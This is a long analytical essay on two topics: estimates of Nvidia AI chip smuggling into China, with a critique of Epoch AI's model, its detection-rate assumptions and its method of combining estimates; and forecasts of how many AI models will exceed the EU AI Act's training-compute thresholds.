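Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected smuggling in 2025. According to Epoch AI, his cumulative estimate was 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI dates the estimate to April 2025, and if that date is right, most of the 2025 figure was a forecast. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of medians and 90% intervals, in thousands. Epoch AI calculated the other two groups' cumulative total by combining their chip counts.

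| Period | Estimate | Chips (thousands) | H100e (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | CNAS | 136 (17–772) | 103 (13–599) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169 (66–440) | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216 (123–388) | 312 (176–565) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280 (110–751) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378 (191–1,012) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466 (211–1,086) | 663 (294–1,593) |

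ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 looks too narrow. It allows for the number of chips to be off by a factor of 1.8, while the CNAS estimate it starts from allows for a factor of 6.7. A projection should normally be at least as uncertain as its starting point, unless it adds a lot of new evidence.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54% higher in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled that year were from the newer Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e in Epoch AI's data.

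The medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result, and half of Epoch AI's model uses CNAS's method and most of its inputs. If 1,565 chips is the wrong figure for a typical vendor, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Counting the alleged cases

The other half of Epoch AI's model is new. It starts from a list of twelve alleged smuggling operations in 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. (The rows below are rounded and don't add up exactly.)

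| Case | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | 19,000 | 18,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the H100e, so the details of these two cases matter a great deal.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They are a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing two figures in the indictment. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but the specific shipments to China that prosecutors describe are worth about $510 million. According to the indictment, most of the servers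 the buyer purchased went to China, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them did. The servers' power needs are some evidence for a high share. The buyer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok, and Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity.

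Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in an audit. The entry of 50,000 chips is the difference between these two numbers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the missing chips may be in a warehouse, so Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

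Epoch AI then reduced the figures for all cases by about 20%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 39%, because some of the reporting may be wrong. Using the middle of each range, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others add up to 191,000 H100e.
2. Reducing this by 20% leaves 153,000.
3. If investigators and journalists have found 25% of all smuggling, the total is 153,000 / 0.25, or about 610,000.

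Epoch AI's own simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this side of the model, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is lower than 610,000, probably because Epoch AI also allowed for some chips in the smaller cases never arriving.

That adjustment seems justified. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) covers one of the smaller cases, in which the owner of the company Hao Global pleaded guilty. Prosecutors say the authorities stopped about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the country. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that apparently reached China, which would be worth about $55 million at Epoch's average price per chip.

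### The detection rate

The third step matters most, because nobody knows what share of smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI's median estimate of 25% is based partly on research on other crimes, which found that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, since catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The table shows how the total changes with the detection rate, before and after the discounts for doubtful cases.

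| Share of smuggling detected | All allegations true (282,000 H100e) | After discounts (153,000 H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

After discounts, lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% raises the estimated total from 190,000 to 1.5 million, a range almost as wide as Epoch AI's interval for this side.

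Epoch AI's report gives two different 90% intervals for this input, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%, in a note. The model probably used the second, because a lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of √(10 × 60) ≈ 24.5%. For 10% to 80% the median would be 28%. The discrepancy has little effect on the central estimate, but a rate of up to 80% would make low totals more likely.

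It's also unclear whether detection rates for tax evasion and fraud apply here. A rate of 25% means that for every chip in a known scheme, three more moved through schemes that nobody has reported. Two schemes make up most of the known total, so the unreported chips would require about six more schemes of that size, or a very large number of small ones. Big schemes leave more traces, such as orders from unknown companies and data centres without servers. The share of chips detected may therefore be well above the share of schemes detected, which would make the true total lower than a 25% rate implies.

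Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies any error in the list of cases. Each alleged H100e adds 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2 H100e to the total. Removing Megaspeed from the list would lower the rough calculation's total from 610,000 to about 430,000.

### The market inside China

The second side of Epoch AI's model estimates how many smuggled chips vendors sell in China. For 2024, it uses CNAS's estimate of 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025, it uses a wider interval, 20 to 200, because fewer journalists counted vendors that year. It also bases sales per vendor on CNAS's estimates, except between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months and that one seller accounted for almost $400 million, so Epoch AI allowed for much larger vendors in that period.

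Epoch AI also changed how the model treats differences between vendors. In the reconstruction of CNAS's estimate, a single random draw sets every vendor's sales, so they are all large or all small together. If each vendor had an independent draw, large and small sales would balance out, and the total would be close to the number of vendors times the mean sales. The mean of this lognormal distribution is about 2,690 chips, while the median is 1,565. The median total for 2024 would therefore rise from 118,000 to about 200,000, and the uncertainty would fall from a factor of 6.3 to about 2. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which vendors share only part of the variation. This seems reasonable, though no data on actual sales support any particular degree of sharing.

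Finally, some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling instead of buying from a vendor. Epoch AI assumed that vendors handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%, and scaled up its total to include the rest. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI had two estimates of the same quantity, 530,000 from the alleged cases and 700,000 from the market. To combine them, it repeatedly drew a random value from each distribution and averaged the two, giving more weight to the alleged cases. The published median is 660,000, although one would expect that weighting to produce a median below 615,000, the midpoint of the two estimates. The published interval is narrower than either of the original intervals.

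Both effects come from averaging the draws, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The long upper tails pull the median of the averages up towards the mean, and the interval narrows because high and low draws partly cancel out.

This treats the errors in the two estimates as independent, which they probably aren't. Five of the twelve alleged cases also appear in the market evidence. They make up only about 3% of the alleged H100e, but there may be more overlap. For example, the Financial Times found Supermicro servers on sale in China, and some of them may be the ones in the indictment. Both estimates also depend on what journalists found and on similar assumptions about the mix of chips.

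The table compares other ways to combine the estimates, using lognormal distributions fitted to the two published results. Epoch AI gave more weight to the alleged cases, but its report doesn't specify how much. The table uses an assumed weight of 60%, which reproduces the published result almost exactly. The table's figures are approximations, not Epoch AI's output.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
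| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of draws, independent errors | 660,000 | 290,000–1.5 million |
| Average of draws, fully correlated errors | 600,000 | 200,000–1.8 million |
| Mixture of the two distributions | 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million |
| Product of the two distributions | 600,000 | 270,000–1.3 million |

A mixture takes each draw from one of the two distributions, here from the one based on alleged cases 60% of the time and the one based on the market 40% of the time. It suits a researcher who thinks one of the two models is roughly right but doesn't know which. Multiplying the distributions is the standard way to combine independent measurements of one quantity. It gives more weight to values that are plausible under both, so it narrows the interval without raising the median much.

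Averaging independent draws fits neither situation well, because both models estimate the same total. It would be correct if the true number were the average of two separate quantities. The mixture seems safest here because the two sides have much in common and the detection rate is uncertain.

The choice hardly affects the median, but it does change the probability of low totals. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true number exceeds 300,000. The probability of a lower number is about 6% with averaged draws and about 16% with the mixture.

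### Responses and new evidence

According to Grunewald, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years saying that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. In October 2026, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is defensible globally, because Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is only about 3% of the world's AI compute. For export controls, however, the relevant comparison is with China's compute, and the same estimate is about a third of that.

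Nvidia also disputes the Megaspeed figure. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that in December 2025 Nvidia's internal review found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. But according to Grunewald, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

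The US government has treated chip smuggling as a serious problem, but its public statements cover individual cases rather than the total number of chips smuggled. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that they disclosed no charges against it. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the departments also said they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

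In the Supermicro case, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, among other charges, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

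New charges also help check a smaller entry on Epoch AI's list, the 10,000 chips from the Singaporean company Aperia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports prosecutors' claim that two firms bought 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025. At eight chips per server, that is about 7,300 chips, so Epoch AI's figure looks plausible. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

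Epoch AI's list does not include some other known cases. In October 2026, the US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million, containing perhaps 10,000 chips. The Information reported a much larger allegation, citing two people who know a former Megaspeed executive. According to Grunewald's account of the report, the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed itself bought, and the claim rests on anonymous sources.

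If the claim is true and most of those shipments took place before 2026, the number of alleged chips would rise from 157,000 to between about 350,000 and 400,000. The detection rate needs updating whenever the list of cases changes, and here it should rise, because discovering such a large operation means that investigators have found a larger share of the total. Keeping the old rate would more than double the estimate from alleged cases and make it too high. The new count could be consistent with Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips, but only if reporters and investigators had by now found most of the smuggled chips.

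The organisation C4ADS, which investigates illicit networks, searched trade and procurement records. According to Diario TI, its September 2026 report identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, which probably contained only a few hundred chips. It also found 56 restricted chips at Chinese universities and research institutes. These counts include only what the available documents show, so they are a minimum and don't contradict the much larger estimates.

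The highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks where AI chips go after production. In November 2026, it estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this into 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, a Blackwell model, or 2.1 million if all were H200s, an improved H100. Both figures assume that the 1.5 gigawatts cover only the chips. If they also cover the rest of the servers and the cooling, there are about half as many chips. Depending on what the gigawatts cover and the mix of chips, the estimate comes to between 1.1 million and 3.8 million H100e.

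Even the low end is well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000. But the SemiAnalysis figure may include most of 2026, and the firm didn't publish the number of chips or a range. SemiAnalysis also says the Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion about the scale of smuggling. If so, the government has an estimate that outside researchers can't examine.

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the others, because it includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Renting them is generally legal, and Epoch AI leaves them out.

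### What CNAS asked officials to do

Grunewald and Fist presented their estimate as a way to help officials set priorities until better data became available. They made six recommendations:

- Chip companies should check their customers more carefully and require the same of their distributors.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, should require sellers to report foreign transfers of more than 100 restricted chips.
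- Chip designers should add software that lets owners prove that their chips are not in China.
- Intelligence agencies should collect more information on smuggling and share it with BIS.
- Congress should reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf.
- Congress should raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million.

Most of this advice doesn't depend on the median. Three of the measures would produce better data on smuggling, which is useful because the range of estimates is so wide. The core of the advice has also stayed the same since the 2023 reports, even though the estimates have risen more than tenfold. In their central case, Grunewald and Aird expected at most a few thousand smuggled chips in 2025, yet they already recommended a register of chip owners and more money for BIS, and suggested looking further into stricter checks on customers.

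The budget request depends a little more on the number of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist calculated that the extra $122 million would pay for itself if it led to fines on 2,100 additional H100s a year. That is 1.5% of their median of 140,000 chips, 12% of the 17,000 at the bottom of their 90% interval, and 21% of 10,000. The target may be achievable even at the low end, though collecting fines from foreign shell companies is difficult. Grunewald and Fist also argue for the increase on national security grounds, but that argument is weaker if few chips were smuggled.

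The size of the estimate matters much more when officials judge whether the controls limit China's compute at all and how much legal sales would add to it. Under the mixture of Epoch AI's two distributions, smuggled chips could make up about 15% to 60% of China's compute. At the low end, the controls would still be a major constraint, and large-scale legal sales would change China's position considerably. At the high end, smugglers would already have supplied more compute than legal imports and domestic production combined.

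## Which AI models cross a training-compute threshold, and how many will

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that these models pose "systemic risk". Their developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. To hire enough staff to enforce these rules, the Commission has to estimate how many models will exceed the threshold in the next few years.

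Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but Heim (2024) argues in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* for using it to select models for closer scrutiny. Developers can calculate it before training, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies with a lot of money. Most of the debate concerns thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The higher figure comes from the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025 that the Trump administration withdrew that May. The Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be.

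### Estimating the compute of one model

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute quite accurately if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the standard formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a more detailed calculation that includes the extra arithmetic for long texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of 6–7%.

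The formula can greatly overestimate training compute if it counts every parameter of a model that uses only some of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct result is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model well over the threshold.

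The best evidence for GPT-4's training compute is about hardware. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which peak at 312 trillion FLOP/s. In 100 days at full speed, they would perform 6.7 × 10^25 operations. Language model training typically reaches 20–60% of peak speed, so the total is probably between 1.3 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a threefold range that is entirely above the EU threshold. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, or about 31% of peak. The number format is another source of error, since an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Erben and colleagues report that when analysts have applied both methods to the same model, the results have differed by at most a factor of 2.

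When neither method is possible, Epoch AI uses test scores. For each test, it takes models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score. It then reads off the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across all the tests. To check the method, Epoch left out models with known compute, one model or family at a time, and tried to recover their compute from their scores:

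| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
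| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0, which is large enough to put models on the wrong side of a threshold. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B both used less than 10^25 FLOP, but the method estimates from their scores that they used more. It also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given score. Epoch doesn't use it for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because working through a problem at length before answering raises their scores without any extra training compute.

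OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is the more capable model, but Epoch AI thinks it used less training compute. This is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published a figure for either model. If Epoch is right, GPT-5 broke the trend of each new GPT model using more compute than the last. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used about three times as much as GPT-4.

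Erben and colleagues had similarly warned that developers might stop training larger models and instead improve existing ones through post-training, the further training on tasks and feedback that follows the main run. Compute thresholds would then no longer identify the most capable models in advance. The researchers saw no sign of this, but GPT-5 is at least a partial sign.

### What developers have to report

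Developers know how many chips and how much text they used, so their own estimates should be much better than anyone else's. But it isn't always clear what counts as training. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) includes all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as generating synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would count only computation that directly contributes to changing the final model's parameters. They would leave out computation used for abandoned experiments or to generate synthetic data that another model could use just as well.

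This choice can greatly change the measured compute. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move but only 10^11 to learn from it, so a definition limited to the learning step would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search for moves, because the resulting positions were useful mainly for training that program.

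The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the study in October 2025. A pool of outside experts produced it, and their work had already informed guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July, which include an annex on training compute. The study presents its authors' views, not the Commission's.

Under the guidelines, developers can estimate compute from either their hardware or the model's architecture, as long as the result is accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes the margin as relative to the reported estimate. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used just over 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used just under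 10^25. An estimate between those two figures can comply with the guidelines without establishing whether the model exceeds the threshold. Six of the 33 models that Epoch lists as above 10^25 have estimates in this range.

The margin is still strict compared with outside estimates, since even Epoch's best confidence grade allows for a factor-of-3 error. To catch false reports, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate, and treating a more than tenfold gap between the two as evidence of non-compliance. This test would catch only crude cheating, because a developer could halve either figure or both without coming near the limit.

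Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that they will meet it. Erben and colleagues interpret "learning" as becoming reasonably certain, and consider when this happens across six stages of development, from hardware planning (up to a year before training) to the end of the training run. They recommend notification once the developer has settled the final design and committed the chips, because its estimate is then reliable and it has not yet used most of the compute. Their timing for this point is inconsistent. The table of stages places it between a few days and two weeks before training starts, while the summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another.

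They also ask regulators to define "reasonable certainty", but don't suggest a probability. Under a 95% standard, a developer whose 90% interval extends a factor of 1.3 either side of its central estimate would have to notify once that estimate reached 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the interval extended a factor of 2 either side, the developer could wait until 2 × 10^25. A high standard would therefore reward developers for keeping their plans vague. A 50% standard would avoid this, because only the central estimate would matter, but it would cause more false alarms.

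### GovAI's forecast

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold in GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers models that are, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. Their method has five steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI. Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast by Romeo Dean for the AI 2027 project expects total AI compute to grow 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which results in 4.1-fold growth.
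2. Assign part of the total to training models for release, 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. Draw the largest model's share of that year's training compute from a lognormal distribution between 5% and 50%.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the central case, models within a factor of 10 of the largest get 90% of it, those in the next tenfold band get 9%, and so on.
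5. Fill each band with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, and count those above the threshold. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The median forecast is easy to reproduce by hand. Each band gets a tenth of the compute of the band above, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so every band contains the same number of models. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that number is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by the largest model's share. The median share is √(5% × 50%) ≈ 15.8%, which gives 14.6 models per band per year. The number of new models above a threshold is then

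14.6 × log₁₀(largest model / threshold).

The table applies this formula to the 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute in the database for 2023, and adds the 23 models above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning's simulation gives for the end of 2024. It also shows their own medians and 90% intervals.

| End of year | Largest model (FLOP) | Above 10^25, by hand | Above 10^25, published | Above 10^26, by hand | Above 10^26, published |
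| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 46 | 45 (32–64) | 8 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 77 | 77 (51–119) | 25 | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 116 | 117 (76–201) | 49 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 163 | 165 (103–306) | 82 | 81 (45–148) |

The close match shows how much depends on a few inputs, above all the largest model's share. In Epoch's data, this share was 46% in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, but only 15% in 2022. With a share of 50%, each tenfold band would contain about five models, and with 5% it would contain 46. Kumar and Manning chose a distribution that gives more weight to low shares because they expect more companies to train very large models. Treating all shares between 5% and 50% as equally likely would lower the median for 10^25 in 2028 from 165 to 137.

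Their interval for growth looks too narrow. They add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the growth rate of 4.1, so 90% of the draws fall between about 3.3 and 4.9. This range includes Dean's forecast but not the 6.3-fold growth in the database. If the two sources had equal weight, the 2028 median would be 195.

The intervals also don't account for gaps in the database. Epoch is much less likely to include a model that is far smaller than the largest ones, and by 2028 a model with 10^25 FLOP will be nearly 2,000 times smaller than the largest in this forecast. Kumar and Manning tested a correction that gives smaller models a larger share of the compute. With a strong correction, the 2028 median rises to 359, which is above the top of the published interval. The result for a moderate correction appears to be missing, because the paper prints the same numbers for it as for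 a separate test in which developers use more of their compute for training. Those numbers include 46 models for 2024, which makes no sense for a moderate correction, since the paper gives 23 with no correction and 19 with a strong one.

Kumar and Manning backtested the model on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 of their 90% intervals contained the actual count. This is rather weak evidence for the forecast, though they call it "considerable evidence". They had set the ranges for the largest model's share and for the division of compute between sizes by looking at data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. In four of the 24 cases, both the whole interval and the actual count were zero. Some medians were also far off. In 2021, for example, 19 models were within a factor of 10 of the largest, while the median prediction was 9. A fairer test would set the ranges from data up to 2020 and then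 predict the following three years.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) appeared a month later and starts from the largest training run rather than total compute. The size of that run is the money spent on chips, multiplied by their speed per dollar and the length of the run. At the beginning of 2025, the largest clusters cost about $3 billion. If the chips are H100s, with price, speed and utilisation at the middle of Epoch's ranges, a 100-day run on such a cluster uses about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, not far from Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, mostly because spending triples each year.

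Epoch then projects how many notable models developers will release each year and draws a size for each one from the historical distribution, in which a few models are close to the largest and most are far smaller. Before drawing, it adjusts the distribution so that the right number of models have more than 10% of the largest model's compute. It does all this for three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
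| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models near the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios rely partly on judgment. Epoch asked 13 of its staff for forecasts, then set spending and the number of models near the largest to roughly match the average answers. It also cut 2030 spending in the aggressive scenario from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion, because the original figure implied more electricity than even a high RAND forecast allowed for.

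Epoch AI's charts show an 80% interval around each scenario. These intervals cover uncertainty about chip price-performance, the length of training runs and the shape of the size distribution. Epoch varies the inputs in the first three rows of the table between scenarios instead, because they are easy to interpret, have data behind them and have a relatively large effect on the results. The intervals therefore leave out spending, the input Epoch is least sure about. Epoch puts its uncertainty about spending in 2030 at a factor of about 300, but spending differs between its scenarios by a factor of only 33.

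When Epoch varied one input at a time, however, the shape of the distribution and the total number of models affected the count above 10^26 more consistently than spending did. By 2030 the largest models will be so far above 10^26 that many models would still exceed it if spending were somewhat lower. Leaving uncertainty about the number of models out of the intervals is therefore at least as serious. Of the inputs the intervals cover, price-performance and training time hardly affect the result.

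Epoch also didn't give the scenarios probabilities, so the range from 10 to 80 isn't a confidence interval, and a regulator can't use the forecast to plan for, say, the 75th percentile. If 10 and 80 were the ends of an 80% interval of a lognormal distribution, the median would be 28 and the 90% interval would be about 7 to 107. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the same date is only 12 to 38. Their median of 24 is close to Epoch's 30, partly because both forecasts use the same database.

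Epoch's backtest is stricter in one respect, because it used only data from before the years it predicted. With data up to 2022, the predicted number of new models in 2024 was off by 5 on average across four thresholds, and with data up to 2019 it was off by 8.5. For comparison, the known total above 10^25 FLOP rose by about 20 in 2024. But the backtest extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from spending, so it tested a simpler model than the one behind the forecast.

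Neither forecast allows much for a break in the trend like GPT-5. Suppose the largest model of 2026 uses no more compute than the largest of 2025. In Epoch's forecast, the other models would be smaller too, so fewer would exceed 10^26. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the effect depends on what developers do with the compute they save. The hand calculation above gives 25 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026. That number falls to 16 if developers use the saved compute to run models or do experiments, and rises to 41 if they train more models of similar size, because no single model takes up much of the total. GPT-5 alone isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

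### Comparing the forecasts with the latest counts

The latest list from Epoch AI has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Epoch considers its estimates precise for only nine of them. It labels another 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and eight of the speculative entries have no figure. Epoch included Google's video generator Veo 3, for instance, because it seemed better than a Meta model that used just under 10^25 FLOP and because Google has plenty of chips. Epoch also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

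Kumar and Manning forecast 32 to 64 models by the end of 2025. The count had reached 33 by the middle of that year, which is consistent with their range, but scoring the forecast properly would require a list that runs through December.

Such a score would still be possible for 10^25 despite missing disclosures. If each of the 25 numerical estimates on Epoch's list is uncertain by a factor of 3, about 21 of those models should actually be above the threshold. Adding the eight models without figures, and giving each of the 22 doubtful models a one-in-five chance, brings the expected total to about 33 again. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval is roughly 29 to 37. A shared error, such as a bias in the benchmark method, would widen this interval, but the count would still be precise enough to show whether a forecast of 32 to 64 was badly wrong.

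The count is even less certain for 10^26. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above that level, and Epoch's estimate for Opus 4 is between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The count could be as low as one, if Opus 4 and all eight models without figures are below the threshold, or as high as ten, if they are all above it. Kumar and Manning predicted 3 to 11 such models by the end of 2025, and Epoch predicted about 10. With data this poor, almost any outcome would seem to fit. The forecasts for the end of 2026 will be hard to score for the same reason, unless developers disclose more.

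Scoring a forecast fairly also requires agreement on what counts as one model. Epoch's forecast treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But the list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, even though Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on an existing model of about GPT-4o's level. Under the EU's rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Few modifications are that large, so modified models should add little to the count.

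Official data could eventually help, since the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk and requires the Commission to publish a list of them. But the list will leave out models that aren't available in the EU, such as some Chinese ones.

### Thresholds relative to the largest model

Any fixed threshold will cover more models as training runs grow. An alternative is to set the threshold relative to the largest model so far, for example at a tenth of its training compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals for those years have lower bounds of 6 or 7 and upper bounds of 25 to 35.

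This stability comes mostly from their assumptions. The hand calculation gives 14.6 models per tenfold band every year, however fast compute grows, because the distribution for the largest model's share never changes. The actual number varied more, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. It will rise if more companies start training models close to the largest. Even so, a count that varies between 7 and 19 is much easier to plan for than one that grows from 45 to 165.

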